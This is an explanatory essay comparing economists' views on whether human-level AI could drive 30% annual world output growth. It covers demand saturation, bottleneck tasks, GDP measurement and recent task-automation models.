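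If redistribution failed, growth might also stop early. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where ten owners already eat all the fish and coconuts they want. Machines replace the hundred workers, who then have no income, and most of the machines sit idle for lack of buyers. In a numerical version without investment, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5% and output drops by almost half. Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall in reality, because owners would probably find new things to buy or invest in and governments would probably respond. But he expects weak demand to slow growth somewhat, and suggests giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund. In his model, the owners have all they want while most people are still poor, which Gaggl's calculation rules out by assuming everyone gets an equal share.

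Gaggl says that whether to steer depends on how confident governments are of reaching plenty within a few decades. Davidson estimates that explosive growth this century is less likely than not, so a government that gave up on steering would be betting on the less likely outcome. But if steering slowed growth from 30% to 20%, people would reach the $1 million ceiling after 21 years instead of 14, and the $4 billion ceiling after 66 instead of 46. If the government didn't steer and growth turned out to be 3%, it would have many displaced workers to support and only about a third more output after ten years to support them with.

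## How the other reviewers differed from Gaggl

Gaggl accepted that explosive growth could start and asked how long it would last. The economists Dietrich Vollrath and Ben Jones doubt that it would start. Vollrath thinks people wouldn't want that much output, and Jones thinks slow tasks would hold the economy back. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a response to an earlier draft, Korinek argues that an AI economy could boom without the boom appearing in GWP.

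### Would people want that much output?

Davidson asked Vollrath how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace humans in every task. Vollrath said roughly 0% for GWP and perhaps 20% for productivity, meaning output per unit of labor and capital. In his companion post for Coefficient Giving, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three once human-level AI exists. The two disagree mostly about what people would do with such productivity.

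People might work less. Suppose productivity rises by 30% a year and a third of the gain reaches wages. Someone who starts work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much by 35, and could retire or cut down to 15 hours a week. If labor and capital fall as fast as productivity rises, GWP doesn't grow.

Reducing inputs could cancel explosive growth only briefly. To offset productivity growth of 30% a year, inputs would have to fall by 23% each year. Going from a 40-hour week to a 15-hour one would offset less than four years of such growth, and after ten years people would be working about three hours a week. Davidson also points out that if robots make the goods, people can stop working without any fall in inputs. Output is then technology times capital (Y = AK) and doesn't depend on labor. Vollrath agrees that this is probably right eventually, but thinks people might then choose to have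 less capital, since a family can use only so many robot servants.

His other argument is about what people buy. When refrigerators became cheap, families spent the money they saved on vacations, surgery and classes rather than on more refrigerators. Vollrath thinks this is typical of broad categories of goods. He argues that people want some of each, so they spend a smaller share of their income on whatever gets cheaper. Since overall growth is weighted by spending, it drifts toward the growth rate of the slowest-growing product.

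Vollrath imagines a product A that improves by 50% a year and a product B that improves by 10%, and then a more extreme pair at 100% and 0%. He doesn't work out the path. The table shows it, assuming that people start by spending half their income on each product, that they raise the ratio of A to B in their purchases by 0.5% when A becomes 1% cheaper relative to B, and that labor and capital stay constant.

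| Years elapsed | Spending on A (50% and 10%) | Growth over the next year | Spending on A (100% and 0%) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 32% | 21% | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 17% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 4% | 11% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the extreme pair, growth is above 30% only in the first year, and output at most quadruples. With the milder pair, output rises about sevenfold in ten years, half of what 30% growth would produce.

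So growth depends heavily on the product that improves most slowly. Vollrath says he would be wrong if AI could improve everything quickly, but he can't see how it would improve a massage or an exercise class, and he doesn't want dinner out with his wife to be more efficient. He expects people to start buying more handmade things, sold precisely because they are inefficient. He also allows that entirely new products could keep growth high for a while. But they can also slow measured growth, as in Trammell's string quartet example. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that economic theory alone is little help in predicting what full automation would do to GDP.

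Davidson replies that some demand doesn't run out. If AI made military power cheap, rival countries might spend more on it. He also suggests that people would build huge numbers of robots to do medical research. Vollrath accepts both points and says he could see people letting robots multiply indefinitely if the robots kept improving human health. That is hard to reconcile with his near-zero probability, which he doesn't revise.

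### What the spending of rich people shows

Gaggl uses Bill Gates to find a ceiling on consumption, which 30% growth would reach in a few decades, while Davidson uses rich people to show how much consumption could grow before reaching it. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so catching up with the United States would multiply GWP by six, which would take almost seven years at 30% growth. In his exchange with Jones, Davidson also considers people who consume $1 million a year. If everyone did, average output per person would rise 100-fold from its current $10,000, which would take 18 years at 30%. He thinks this would need little new infrastructure because the goods already exist.

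Davidson's $10,000 is less than half of Gaggl's starting figure, probably because he converts incomes at market exchange rates while Gaggl adjusts for local prices. It would take about 14 years from Gaggl's figure. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, and the two uses of it don't conflict.

Vollrath thinks the example of Jeff Bezos supports his own argument. Bezos is about 60,000 times as rich as Vollrath but doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He reinvests most of his income and probably spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of labor, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn. Nobody can mass-produce such a suit, because the buyer is paying for the handwork.

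Davidson asks why consumption wouldn't still rise enormously if everyone bought what Bezos buys. Vollrath answers with an economy of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, each of which takes two units of inputs. Productivity, output divided by inputs, is 10,099 / 20,099, or slightly more than a half. If all 100 people consumed like Bezos, productivity would fall to 1,000,000 / 2,000,000, or exactly a half.

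Productivity falls a little, but output rises 99-fold, and GWP measures output. The example therefore helps Davidson if something can supply about 100 times as many inputs. Robots might, except where buyers insist on human work. That exception is the strongest version of Vollrath's point, but it applies only to that part of spending.

Jones has a different objection to Davidson's use of the rich. Average income in the United States is around 100 times that of the very poorest countries, and those countries already fail to adopt existing technology. Economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and Jones sees no argument that AI would fix them. Davidson answers that differences in skill also explain much of the gap. Skilled expatriates earn nearly as much in poor countries as in rich ones, so AI that did skilled work could raise incomes in poor countries. This is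 a reasonable answer about skill, but it doesn't address corruption or conflict.

By the end of the exchange, Vollrath is sure that productivity will reach some maximum but is open to the possibility that it will be 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Gaggl would hardly object to that. They differ on speed, since Vollrath thinks reaching the maximum could take decades or centuries.

### Whether GWP would record the boom

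Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people consume and what they invest to produce more for people. Korinek points out that much of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, counts only as an intermediate good, a cost of producing something else. If AI systems mostly produced things for one another, little of that output would appear in GDP. The AI systems might even bid up the price of energy and make people poorer.

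Korinek imagines two islands that trade. Humans on one sell oil to AIs on the other in return for amazing services. The AI economy almost doubles every year. The human economy grows modestly, because AI services are a small part of what humans buy and their own energy keeps getting more expensive. If those services made up a constant 2% of human spending, for example, doubling them every year would add only about 1.4 percentage points to growth. Korinek calls an AI boom alongside a relatively stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

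Korinek's island scenario is nearly the opposite of Gaggl's assumption that people own everything AI makes. It also weakens the link between Davidson's question and his reason for asking it, because AI transforms the world while GWP growth stays ordinary. Davidson later told Jones that he wanted to distinguish human GDP from AI GDP more clearly, and that 30% growth could plausibly last longer in the AI economy.

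### Whether past growth is any guide

Davidson cites the tenfold rise in growth from 0.3% to 3% as a precedent for another tenfold rise, to 30%. Jones replies that the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate you pick. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth possible. He finds it safer to say that growth has risen by about three percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of nearly thirty percentage points.

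Davidson agrees, and says he relies on the argument less as a result. He suggests using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of GWP, which rules out arbitrarily low ones. He adds that his imagined economist of 1600 would have reached the wrong conclusion by reasoning as Jones does.

Vollrath and Korinek both give examples of how extrapolating past growth can produce absurd results. Vollrath's daughter tripled in weight in her first year, and he calculates that she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate. Korinek notes that the size of animals grew at an accelerating rate up to the dinosaurs, and that extrapolating from this would give animals tall enough to touch the moon. He would give some weight to steady growth, some to accelerating growth and a significant amount to neither pattern holding.

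Of these reviewers, Korinek is the closest to Gaggl. He attributes the change around the industrial revolution to a structural break, meaning that the economy began to follow different rules. AI that replaced labor would be another break, so economists can't use earlier data to predict when it will happen unless they find some slow process by which technology has been getting better at replacing labor. He sees no clear sign of one. He still takes accelerating growth seriously "over time spans that matter for humans", though not forever, and names energy as a possible limit.

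### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones calls 30% growth "very unlikely" but doesn't give a probability. The things people want but produce inefficiently take up a growing share of GDP. Farming used to be about half of US GDP and is now a couple of percent, because food became cheap as farmers got better at producing it. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. The cost of computing has likewise improved by more than 30% a year, but growth in the wider economy hasn't accelerated.

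Jones adds that automating a task may not be enough for explosive growth. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but buying more of them won't get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Someone has to invent a faster way to travel. Research can also have bottlenecks. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for one. These limits are a problem for Gaggl, who assumes that AI replaces people in all production and then takes 30% growth as given.

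Davidson answers that AI could do a great deal before such limits mattered. It could provide unlimited medical, legal and business advice over existing networks. It could talk a less-skilled worker through a repair, and later direct robots to do the work. Jones expects these services' share of GDP to fall toward zero, as corn's did.

They also disagree about the size of the gain. Jones says that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold rise. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 2/3, a value he understands to be standard, which gives

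Y = (½ × ∞^(−½) + ½ × 1^(−½))^(−2) = (½)^(−2) = 4.

In this formula, Jones's figure of 50% requires an elasticity of about 0.37. Both results leave out the people who used to do the automated tasks. If those people moved to the other half of the tasks, output would at least double, however poorly one task substituted for another, and with Davidson's elasticity it would rise eightfold. Jones's figure therefore looks too low.

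Even an eightfold rise equals only about eight years of 30% growth, and Davidson's definition requires more than ten. To produce ten years of such growth, AI would have to take over about 58% of tasks if displaced workers moved to the remaining ones, and 73% if they didn't. Bottlenecks this strong would allow a short growth explosion if AI could do well over half of all tasks.

Jones also expects political resistance from pilots, doctors, public-sector unions and the owners of airplanes that new inventions would make worthless. Davidson accepts that this could cause long delays but not that it would stop growth permanently, because any region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others. If the others kept selling it whatever it needed, a region with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3% would account for half of GWP in about 20 years.

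At the end of the exchange, Jones says that a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, seems more plausible to him. A century of it would make people 250 billion times as rich, which he considers practically the same as infinite growth. This position is close to Gaggl's "at least for some time".

### Bottleneck models since 2021

In 2021 Ben Jones saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, but by 2025 he was modeling what servers full of superintelligent researchers would achieve. His paper *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) treats research as a large set of tasks. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs (γ), how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks (θ). The value of θ is always negative, and the lower it is, the more the slow tasks hold back the rest.

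In this model, making AI 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. As AI improves, its tasks cost less and that share shrinks, so each further improvement matters less. Suppose people once did all the research and AI now does its share at no cost. Jones's formula then implies that a fixed budget produces progress at most

(1 − γ)^((1 − θ)/θ)

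times as fast as before. With θ at −1, that is 4 times for half of the tasks, 100 times for 90% and 10,000 times for 99%. With the strongest possible bottlenecks, the figures are 2, 10 and 100. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as they did in the twentieth century (φ = −2), a one-off hundredfold speed-up eventually leaves technology only 4.6 times as advanced, worth about six years of 30% growth. The formula has no ceiling when γ is 1, which is the case Gaggl imagines when AI completely replaces people in producing ideas.

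Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole US economy. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at any given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity would not have happened. This automation may be the slow process that Korinek was looking for, though Jones and Tonetti dated each task's automation by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

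In their model, both goods production and research can become more automated over time. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. They call that slow, but it is well before Davidson's deadline of 2100. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) adds that bottlenecks could delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

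In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, explosive growth takes much less automation, roughly 50 to 70% of tasks, and growth may pass 20% a year with 30% automated. Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, describes GATE as combining a model of AI development based on computing power with models of task automation and economic growth. GATE's results don't have to conflict with the bottleneck argument. With Davidson's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks and moving the workers to the remaining tasks could nearly triple output, which is enough for about six years of 20% growth if the change happened quickly. After that, growth would slow unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

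Much of the current dispute is therefore about speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Coey quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, so the dates seem to depend heavily on the scenario or the calibration. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, believing that automation will happen sooner than Chad Jones is willing to imagine.
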